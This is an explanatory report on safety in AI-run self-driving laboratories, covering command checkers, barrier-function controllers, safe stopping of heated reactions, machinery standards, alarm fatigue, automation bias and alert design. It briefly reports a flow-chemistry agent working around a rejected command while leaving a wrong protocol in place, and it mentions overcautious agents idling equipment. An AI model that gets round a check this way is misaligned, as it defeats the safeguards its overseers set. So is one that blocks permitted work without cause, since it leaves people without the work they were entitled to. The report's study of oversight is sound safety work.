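About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new maximum was entered directly in the database, bypassing the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections and the change did no harm, but a limit protects the laboratory only if it is as hard to change as it was to approve.

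Nobody used the emergency stop during the trial. It blocks new submissions and freezes the agent until a person releases it, but an injection already under way continues. That is reasonable for a seven-minute run with 0.2 microlitres of sample. Liu and colleagues say they have not tested pausing the campaign when a condition triggers human review, then letting a person resume or abort it. Their trial is therefore good evidence that an agent can work for hours within set limits, but no evidence about how well the system hands over a problem to a person.

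### Rules against robot collisions

Robot arms can cause damage even when the chemistry is harmless. At the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, a dosing machine's glass door broke because a programmer forgot to include the command to open it. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, a 2024 paper by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, describes a program that checks every command before the equipment receives it.

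RABIT checks commands against 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab. The team drew these rules from three months of recorded commands, the lab's existing scripts and conversations with its researchers. One general rule forbids an arm to enter a device whose door is closed. A lab-specific rule allows a container into the centrifuge only if it has a stopper. After each command, RABIT also compares the equipment's reported state with its expected state. If a command breaks a rule or the states don't match, RABIT halts the experiment and alerts the user.

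The team deliberately broke each rule in a simulator or on a testbed with cheap robot arms and cardboard models of the instruments. RABIT caught every violation. This shows that the rules worked as written, but not that they covered every danger. A collaborator then added the kinds of errors an inexperienced programmer might make to the scripts, and one error made two arms collide without an alert. The arms used different coordinate systems, and converting between them left an average error of 3 centimetres, too large to predict a collision reliably. The team solved this by letting only one arm move at a time, or by giving each arm its own space behind a virtual wall.

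RABIT's basic check took about 0.03 seconds. Simulating the arm's whole path added about 2 seconds and more than doubled the running time, mostly because of the simulator's graphics. Without the simulation, RABIT checks only where a movement ends, so it could miss an obstacle along the way.

### What Safe-SDL proposes

*Safe-SDL* goes much further than these systems, but it is mostly a design. Zhang and colleagues want each laboratory to express its operating limits as mathematical conditions and check every planned action against them. A controller close to the equipment would use a control barrier function to correct unsafe commands as they arrive.

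A barrier function h measures the distance from a limit. For a reactor that must stay below 90 °C, h = 90 − T, where T is its temperature. The controller allows the margin to shrink only in proportion to what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

If γ is 0.2 per minute, the reactor may warm by at most 4 °C a minute at 70 °C, 2 °C a minute at 80 °C and not at all at 90 °C. When the agent asks for faster heating, the controller chooses the permitted command closest to the request.

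The guarantee holds only if a permitted command always exists. In the runaway example from the previous section, full cooling could no longer keep up at 90 °C, so the controller could do nothing. Heating and full cooling balance at about 87 °C, so the limit for that reactor would have to be below that temperature. Someone must measure how much heat the reaction produces before choosing the limit, and the controller still needs an accurate thermometer.

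Zhang and colleagues also propose treating each operation like a database transaction. The software would record the request, reserve the equipment, simulate the action, check the result, carry out the action and confirm the outcome. This should catch conflicts between programs that share a robot. Unlike a database, however, a laboratory cannot undo an action that fails halfway if it has already mixed two chemicals.

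The paper gives the example of a planner that issued a command to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the safety software rejected the command, and the planner switched to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call this a documented intervention, but they give no date, laboratory or measured temperatures, so it is best read as a worked example. They also suggest giving a system more autonomy after a long record without incidents, typically hundreds of operations. Hundreds of operations without an incident are weak evidence that a system won't cause rare, severe harm such as an explosion.

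*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, a 2025 perspective article by Leong and colleagues, likewise argues for safeguards but does not test them. Liu and colleagues cite it among the works that call for human oversight, interlocks and records that others can audit. The proposals are sensible, but these papers do not show how many accidents the safeguards would prevent or how often they would stop good experiments.

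### Why stopping can be dangerous

Wattoo and colleagues chose to halt the experiment after any violation because the Hein Lab recommended it, but they warn that halting can create a hazard. A robot arm that stops while holding a volatile chemical may be in the way of someone walking past. A pipetting robot may need to finish a movement before it stops, which is partly why AEGIS took about 13 seconds to pause. With a heated reaction, the danger comes from heat that the chemicals have not yet released.

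Suppose a robot feeds a reagent into a stirred vessel of toluene at 70 °C over 60 minutes. The reaction gives off heat, and a cooling jacket holds the temperature steady. If all the reagent reacted with no cooling, the mixture would warm by 150 °C. Each portion of reagent survives for six minutes on average before it reacts, so the vessel normally contains 6 ÷ 60, or 10 per cent, of the total as unreacted reagent. If the feed and the cooling both stop, the highest temperature the mixture can reach is roughly

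70 + 150 × (unreacted share of the reagent)

or 85 °C. This assumes that no heat escapes, that the amount of liquid barely changes and that no other reaction starts at the higher temperature. Toluene boils at 111 °C, so there is some margin.

| What happens | Unreacted share | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Feed and cooling stop together | 10% | 85 °C |
| Cooling stops, but the feed runs for ten more minutes | 27% in total | 110 °C |
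| The stirrer fails unnoticed and half the reagent collects in a separate layer | 50% | 145 °C, if the layers then mix without cooling |
| The robot adds everything at once and the cooling fails | 100% | 220 °C |

The last two temperatures are above toluene's boiling point. In an open vessel, the solvent would boil off as flammable vapour, and in a closed one the pressure would rise.

Halting only the agent may be the worst stop, because the pump could keep following its last command. Cutting all the power is better in this example, but it also switches off the stirrer and the cooling. In the safe state, the feed is closed and the heater is off, while the stirring and temperature control keep running. At 70 °C, the unreacted reagent falls to a twentieth of its starting level in 18 minutes. The laboratory can then cool the vessel to room temperature.

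Immediately cooling a reaction that is still under control slows it, so unreacted reagent stays in the vessel and releases its heat when someone warms the mixture to resume. If the temperature is already climbing out of control, the laboratory should use full cooling at once and deal with the leftover reagent later.

The safe state also has to survive a power cut. A feed valve that springs shut and a coolant valve that springs open need no electricity, though the coolant still needs a source of pressure. The stirrer would need backup power. A separate temperature switch, set at perhaps 80 °C, could close the feed without a signal from the agent or the main thermometer.

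Restarting needs as much care as stopping. If the stirrer has failed and a layer of reagent has formed, switching the stirrer back on can mix everything within seconds. An automatic restart after a lost connection, as in RoBridge, is reasonable for a reactor that holds less than a millilitre, but on this vessel it could set off the reaction that the stop was meant to prevent. A person should find out how much reagent has built up before restarting the stirrer.

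### Fixed rules and the agent's judgement

The main arguments for fixed interlocks are speed and predictability. RABIT's basic check takes a few hundredths of a second, whereas the language model in AEGIS took several seconds. A laboratory can also trigger each rule to confirm that it works, as Wattoo and colleagues did. An agent may respond differently to the same event from one attempt to the next.

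An agent may also try to get around an obstacle, as the flow-chemistry agent did when it changed the rejected acquisition time but left the wrong NMR protocol in place. A fixed rule requiring a fluorine protocol for every fluorine peak search would have caught the mistake before the first run.

The case for judgement is that fixed rules cover only what their writers foresaw. RABIT had no rule that could detect a second moving arm. Because each request was valid and each analysis had passed, RoBridge accepted every zero yield that the technician later told the agent to discard. Tight limits can also lead people to ignore alarms, as happened at Texas City. An agent can consider more of the context, as one did when it used the missing acetanilide peaks to tell failed transfers from failed reactions.

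These arguments apply to different decisions. An agent usually has time to examine the raw data behind a doubtful chromatogram, and it would be hard to write a fixed rule covering every way the chromatogram could be wrong. A closed door, a maximum pressure or a rising reactor temperature is easy to define and may leave no time for discussion.

A laboratory can let the agent stop an experiment or tighten a limit by itself, but require a person to loosen a limit or clear a serious fault. For example, a person has to release Liu and colleagues' emergency stop. The drawback is that an overcautious agent can leave the equipment idle. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the robot was busy for only 34 of 128 hours, though mostly because of nights and a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation.

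### What laws and standards require

The European Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and stops the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. The emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The directive also requires that losing or regaining power not lead to a dangerous situation. A reactor that overheats whenever its cooling pump loses power would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

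The directive exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. The exemption may cover a one-off prototype, but under the European Commission's guidance it does not cover permanently installed equipment for general research. A separate directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC) requires employers to provide a control that stops the equipment completely and safely, and an emergency stop where the hazard and the normal stopping time make one necessary.

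Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It adds a rule for control systems that change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy. These systems must not take a machine beyond its defined task and range of movement, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately, category 1 brings them to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on after the halt. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1 and to use a physical device that a person operates by hand. The on-screen emergency stop in the chromatography trial would not qualify, although an enclosed instrument of that kind may not need one. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required every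 industrial robot to have an emergency stop independent of its protective stop, which halts the arm when, for example, someone opens a gate.

These rules allow a laboratory to keep some equipment powered during an emergency stop. For the heated vessel, the emergency button could stop the robot arm and the feed pump but leave the stirrer and cooling running on a separate circuit, if a risk assessment shows that keeping them on is safer.

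The United States has less specific rules for laboratories. The federal laboratory standard (29 CFR 1910.1450) requires a written plan for protecting staff from hazardous chemicals, but it doesn't prescribe an emergency stop. The stricter federal rules on process safety generally apply only to large quantities, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms) of flammable liquid. Engineers in chemical plants often follow IEC 61511, which calls for enough separation between the safety shutdown and the ordinary control system that a failure in one does not disable the other. A small laboratory can apply the same principle by fitting the heater with a separate temperature cut-out that has its own sensor.

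## What happens when an alert reaches a person

A temperature cut-out can switch off a heater by itself, but it can't free a jammed rack or decide whether a zero yield is real. Laboratories hand such problems to people. The handover works only if someone receives the alert, understands it and can act in time.

### Who is there to answer

When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out in the A-Lab at night, the work stops. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that a sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. The magazine doesn't report how often this happens or how quickly students respond.

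The A-Lab's first campaign tested about 350 recipes in 17 days, or 21 a day, and the team reported faults at a rate of 3.9 per cent, which implies roughly 0.8 interruptions a day. If they occur at random hours, about one eight-hour night in four has at least one. Students on a rota could manage this, but the load grows with the number of samples.

Some laboratories have few people who can respond to an alert. Scientific American describes a $1-million robotic system at the Innovative Genomics Institute that studies microbes from cattle guts and has a staff of one automation engineer and one microbiologist. If the robot fails while the engineer is away, the alert may reach someone who can't repair it.

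AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, shows how much can depend on such help. Its AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run it. In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read them back correctly. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that one cycle took 11,382 hardware operations. Even if one operation in 10,000 failed, the chance of at least one failure per cycle would be 1 − 0.9999¹¹³⁸², or 68 per cent.

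Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that a few equipment failures required human help, and people also prepared the reagents, restocked supplies and interpreted some of the results. In *Nature*'s news story, which Turner quotes, Julius Lucks, an outside synthetic biologist, questioned the level of oversight: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of the researchers behind AutoDNA, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause running experiments.

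A technician can clear a blockage without overseeing the experiment, and may have no idea whether the last reading made sense. AutoDNA simulates its instrument code before running it. The simulation can catch an attempt to measure a sample that isn't there yet, but it can't show that a real detector has drifted.

### What frequent false alarms do to attention

An alert can reach a phone or a screen and still get no response. Most of the measured evidence comes from hospitals, where staff exposed to constant alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue.

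Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from patient monitors in three Swedish emergency departments over two months, or between 10 and 18 for every hour a nurse worked. About 86 per cent were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor loses a signal, for example because an electrode has come loose.

Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones after 132 seconds. A quarter of the less severe alarms took almost 15 minutes or longer to confirm. For every 100 extra alarms an hour, the median delay rose by about 21 seconds for less severe alarms but by less than one second for the most severe. Staff seem to have prioritized the most severe alarms, which is a good reason to give laboratory alerts different levels of urgency. But staff can confirm an alarm without treating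 the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not measure how many alarms were false.

They also interviewed 20 staff, almost all of whom said that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. The departments had assigned nobody to the central screens. One physician described colleagues who don't react because they think the alarm is someone else's problem. An alert sent to a shared Slack channel could easily go unanswered for the same reason, so a laboratory should name one person for each shift and a second who gets the alert if the first doesn't answer.

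Figures from intensive care are more extreme. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, reports that about 72 to 99 per cent of alarms in earlier studies needed no action. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* cites a range of 85 to 99 per cent from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and has linked poor alarm management to patient deaths. These ranges are hard to compare because some studies count only false alarms and others include correct alarms about trivial changes.

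*Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a study of an alarm-fatigue questionnaire, cites estimates that each intensive-care bed produces 100 to 400 alarms a day and that staff spend nearly a third of their time on false ones. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* mentions a children's hospital where 95 per cent of 5,300 daily alarms were false, so staff had to find about 265 real alarms among them each day.

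People also change the equipment to stop it from interrupting them. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* describes nurses who responded to false alarms by ignoring the monitors, moving the thresholds or switching the alarms off. In a laboratory, such changes would disable the detector for everyone who relied on it later, including the agent.

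In process plants, one fault can trigger hundreds of alarms. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the Health and Safety Executive's report *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). EEMUA, an association of equipment users, recommends an average of less than one every ten minutes in normal operation. A network failure in a robotic laboratory could likewise stop every instrument at once, so the software should group alerts that share a likely cause.

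These effects probably run in the same direction in research laboratories, since a loose temperature probe causes much the same kind of false alarm as a loose electrode, but their sizes may differ. A nurse hears the alarm in the room and can look at the patient, whereas a chemist at home sees a message and can check only the cameras and files. Laboratories also send far fewer alerts, but hospitals have staff awake all night, and those staff have a stronger reason to respond to an alarm about a patient than a chemist has to respond to one about a powder.

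### How many alerts one person can handle

Suppose a laboratory has eight chromatographs, each doing 50 runs a day, and a detector as good as the bubble classifier, with a recall r of 92 per cent and a false-alarm rate f of 2.6 per cent. The base rate b is one faulty run in 100, and a person needs 15 minutes to open the files, study the trace and decide. The daily workload is

hours = runs × [r × b + f × (1 − b)] × minutes per alert ÷ 60

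The second column of the table shows what happens if the laboratory adds four detectors for other kinds of fault, each with the same false-alarm rate, while the number of real faults does not change.

| | One detector | Five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts per day | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| False alerts per day | 10.3 | 48.9 |
| Hours of work per day | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| Alerts in an eight-hour night | 4.7 | 17.5 |
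| Chance that another alert arrives during the 15 minutes | 14% | 42% |

Alerts from one detector take up nearly half a working day and wake someone several times a night. Five detectors produce more work than one person can handle in a shift, even though each detector looks accurate on its own. The last row is based on the assumption that alerts arrive at random. Real faults cluster, so overlaps would be more common than the row shows.

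The easiest remedy is not to wake anyone for alerts that can wait. The bubble classifier examines a run only after it has finished, so the software could list these alerts for the morning and withhold the doubtful results from the optimiser.

Very large laboratories also have to combine alerts. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates with 1,536 wells, according to Scientific American. If each well counted as one experiment, a false-alarm rate of 2.6 per cent would produce about 8,000 false alerts a day. The same rate applied to whole plates would produce about five a day, but a fault in a single well might then go unreported.

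### Whether the person understands the alert

Even attentive people can get a short message wrong. Clinical laboratories telephone the ward when a result suggests that a patient is in danger. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) had the person receiving the call repeat the message, which revealed errors in 29 of 822 calls, or 3.5 per cent. A written laboratory alert avoids mishearing, but a tired reader can still open the file for the wrong well, so the reply should include the sample number as well as "continue" or "stop".

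A harder problem is over-trust in automation, when people accept what a machine reports without checking it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Some also had an automated aid that usually announced important events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent. Both groups could see the gauges, but those with the aid had largely stopped looking at them. Chemists who receive alerts from a detector may also stop reading the chromatograms it does not flag.

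People can also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. This matters for laboratories that leave the night shift to a student. Unlike the radiologists in this study, a chemist can repeat a measurement or run a control sample, so over-trust may do less damage in a laboratory. Researchers could measure over-trust among chemists fairly easily by showing them a set of old alerts, some with a deliberately wrong explanation, and comparing their decisions.

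Operators can also trust an agent too little. After the overnight crash in the flow-chemistry campaign, the agent advised checking the instrument logs. The operator overrode that advice, and the results that followed turned out to be unreliable. The operator had understood the message but had no easy way to tell which explanation was right.

### Whether the person can act in time

Some repairs need a person at the bench. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm at the University of Notre Dame whose agent asks an operator for help with anything out of reach, such as refills, exchanging vessels or moving cables. During a four-hour experiment to make a conductive gel, the agent waited for the operator for 21 minutes and 25 seconds in total, about 9 per cent of the time. The operator was in the laboratory, but at night the first request for a refill could have held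 up the work until morning.

Safety rules may also prevent a remote repair. A technician must sign off the vials at RoboChem-Flex's own computer, so someone who gets an alert at home can't approve a changed layout without travelling to the laboratory. Möller and colleagues provide a read-only status display on that computer, so people in the room see the same robot status as the remote agent. A technician on the telephone with a chemist could use it to check that they are discussing the same fault.

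Remote-controlled arms could reduce the need to travel. Wu and colleagues tested this with six men who had little experience of remote control. The men steered a robot arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that the user can push, lift and twist, while watching video from a camera on the arm's wrist. In coupled mode, the knob controlled all six directions of movement and rotation. In decoupled mode, it controlled four, and keys controlled the other two, both rotations. The men made 86 attempts to repair three staged faults.

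| Staged fault | Attempts | Gain in success rate with decoupled controls |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted transfer of a vial | 28 | 15 points (71% to 86%) |
| Missing vial holder | 30 | 6 points |
| Dropped vial | 28 | 22 points |
| All faults, as reported | 86 | 9.9 points (70.5% to 80.4%) |

The overall gain does not fit the rest of the table. Wu and colleagues say that the two modes were equally represented, in which case the three separate gains would average about 14 points. Both figures are uncertain because, with 43 attempts per mode, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the higher success rate could be due to chance.

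The result for speed is stronger. Among successful attempts, decoupled controls saved 25.6 seconds on average (95 per cent confidence interval 14.2 to 36.6 seconds). The reported p-value of 0.031 is the lowest this test can give with six people, 2 × (½)⁶, so all six were faster with the decoupled controls.

In a second study, eight people made 12 attempts each to steer the arm around obstacles and aim its camera at a marker. Fewer than half of their first and second attempts succeeded, but everyone succeeded on the sixth. Successful attempts took 77 seconds on average without guidance and 39 seconds after a demonstration that broke the movement into stages. The guided attempts always came later, so practice may explain much of the improvement.

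The early failures are the most useful result for a laboratory that plans to rely on remote repair. Faults that need a robot arm to fix are rare, so a person woken to deal with one may not have tried a repair in months. Unsuccessful attempts in the first study included collisions, overstretched arms and movements that triggered the robot's force protection. A failed repair could therefore break something that the fault had left intact. Regular practice on an empty deck would be an easy precaution.

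Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small and their faults simplified. They also demonstrated a remotely controlled arm cleaning up a simulated chemical spill and disposing of sharp waste, but did not measure its performance. A more important limitation for escalation is that every attempt began with an operator already at the controls who had been given the task. Nobody had to wake up, log in or work out what had gone wrong. If those steps take 20 minutes, saving 25 seconds at the controls makes little difference.

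The acceptable delay depends on the experiment. The A-Lab's air-stable powders could mostly wait until morning, but a runaway reaction like the one at T2 Laboratories leaves only minutes. The laboratory can't rely on a person to stop a reaction like that, though a person can help decide what to do afterward.

### What an alert should contain

A useful alert lets someone who has just woken up decide what to do without reconstructing the whole campaign. The table gives an example for a flow-chemistry robot that has recorded two zero yields in a row.

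| Item | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Both spectra, the last good spectrum and a picture of the vials | Several documented cases |
| Recent instrument history | An analysis crashed six hours ago; last control passed yesterday; reagent last refilled three days ago | A few documented cases |
| The agent's explanation | A reagent may have run out; repeating the best recipe would test this | Mixed |
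| Time left to decide | The next run starts in 40 minutes | Mostly reasoning |
| What happens if nobody answers | The robot pauses after the current run and the software calls a second person after 20 minutes | Reasoning from past failures |

Including raw data in an alert has the best support. A spectrum showed that one suspicious zero was probably real, and side-view video showed pipette tips pressed against the bottom of the wells in Google's dye tests. In the droplet campaign, the agent had no camera image and kept blaming the liquid for a change caused by a shifted light. Each case shows which fact was missing, but these are individual cases, and none of the teams compared people's decisions with and without the raw data.

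Instrument history matters because many faults are visible only across runs. The team at Emerald Cloud Lab discovered broken check valves when it compared eight instruments. A single bubble alert would have looked like a nuisance. Even a short history also helps the person reading the alert judge how much a successful retry means.

The mammography results suggest that the agent's explanation could save the person time or mislead them. It would be safer to show the person the data and ask for their view before revealing the agent's. The explanation should also include evidence that could prove it wrong. Xu and colleagues require something similar. After each step, their agent records what it believes has happened, then reads an instrument and records whether the reading agrees. In the gel experiment, camera pictures showed that a lid the agent believed it was holding was lying on the bench,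 so it picked the lid up again. A person can use such a record to find where the agent's belief and the instrument first disagreed. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this improves an operator's decisions.

The only evidence for putting a deadline in an alert is indirect, and comes from the much faster response to severe alarms in the Swedish hospitals. The deadline must also be accurate. If every alert gives people ten minutes and nothing has happened after an hour, they will learn to ignore the deadline as they do a false alarm.

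The default response to an unanswered alert matters most when the rest of the system has failed. When the liquid nitrogen ran out at the Karolinska Institute over Christmas, five days passed before anyone noticed. A better-worded message would not have saved the samples if nobody read it. A laboratory should therefore choose a default that assumes no one will come until after the longest holiday, and test it by leaving a practice alert unanswered. A pause is probably enough for the flow-chemistry robot, but a heated reactor should reach its safe state before the software sends the message.
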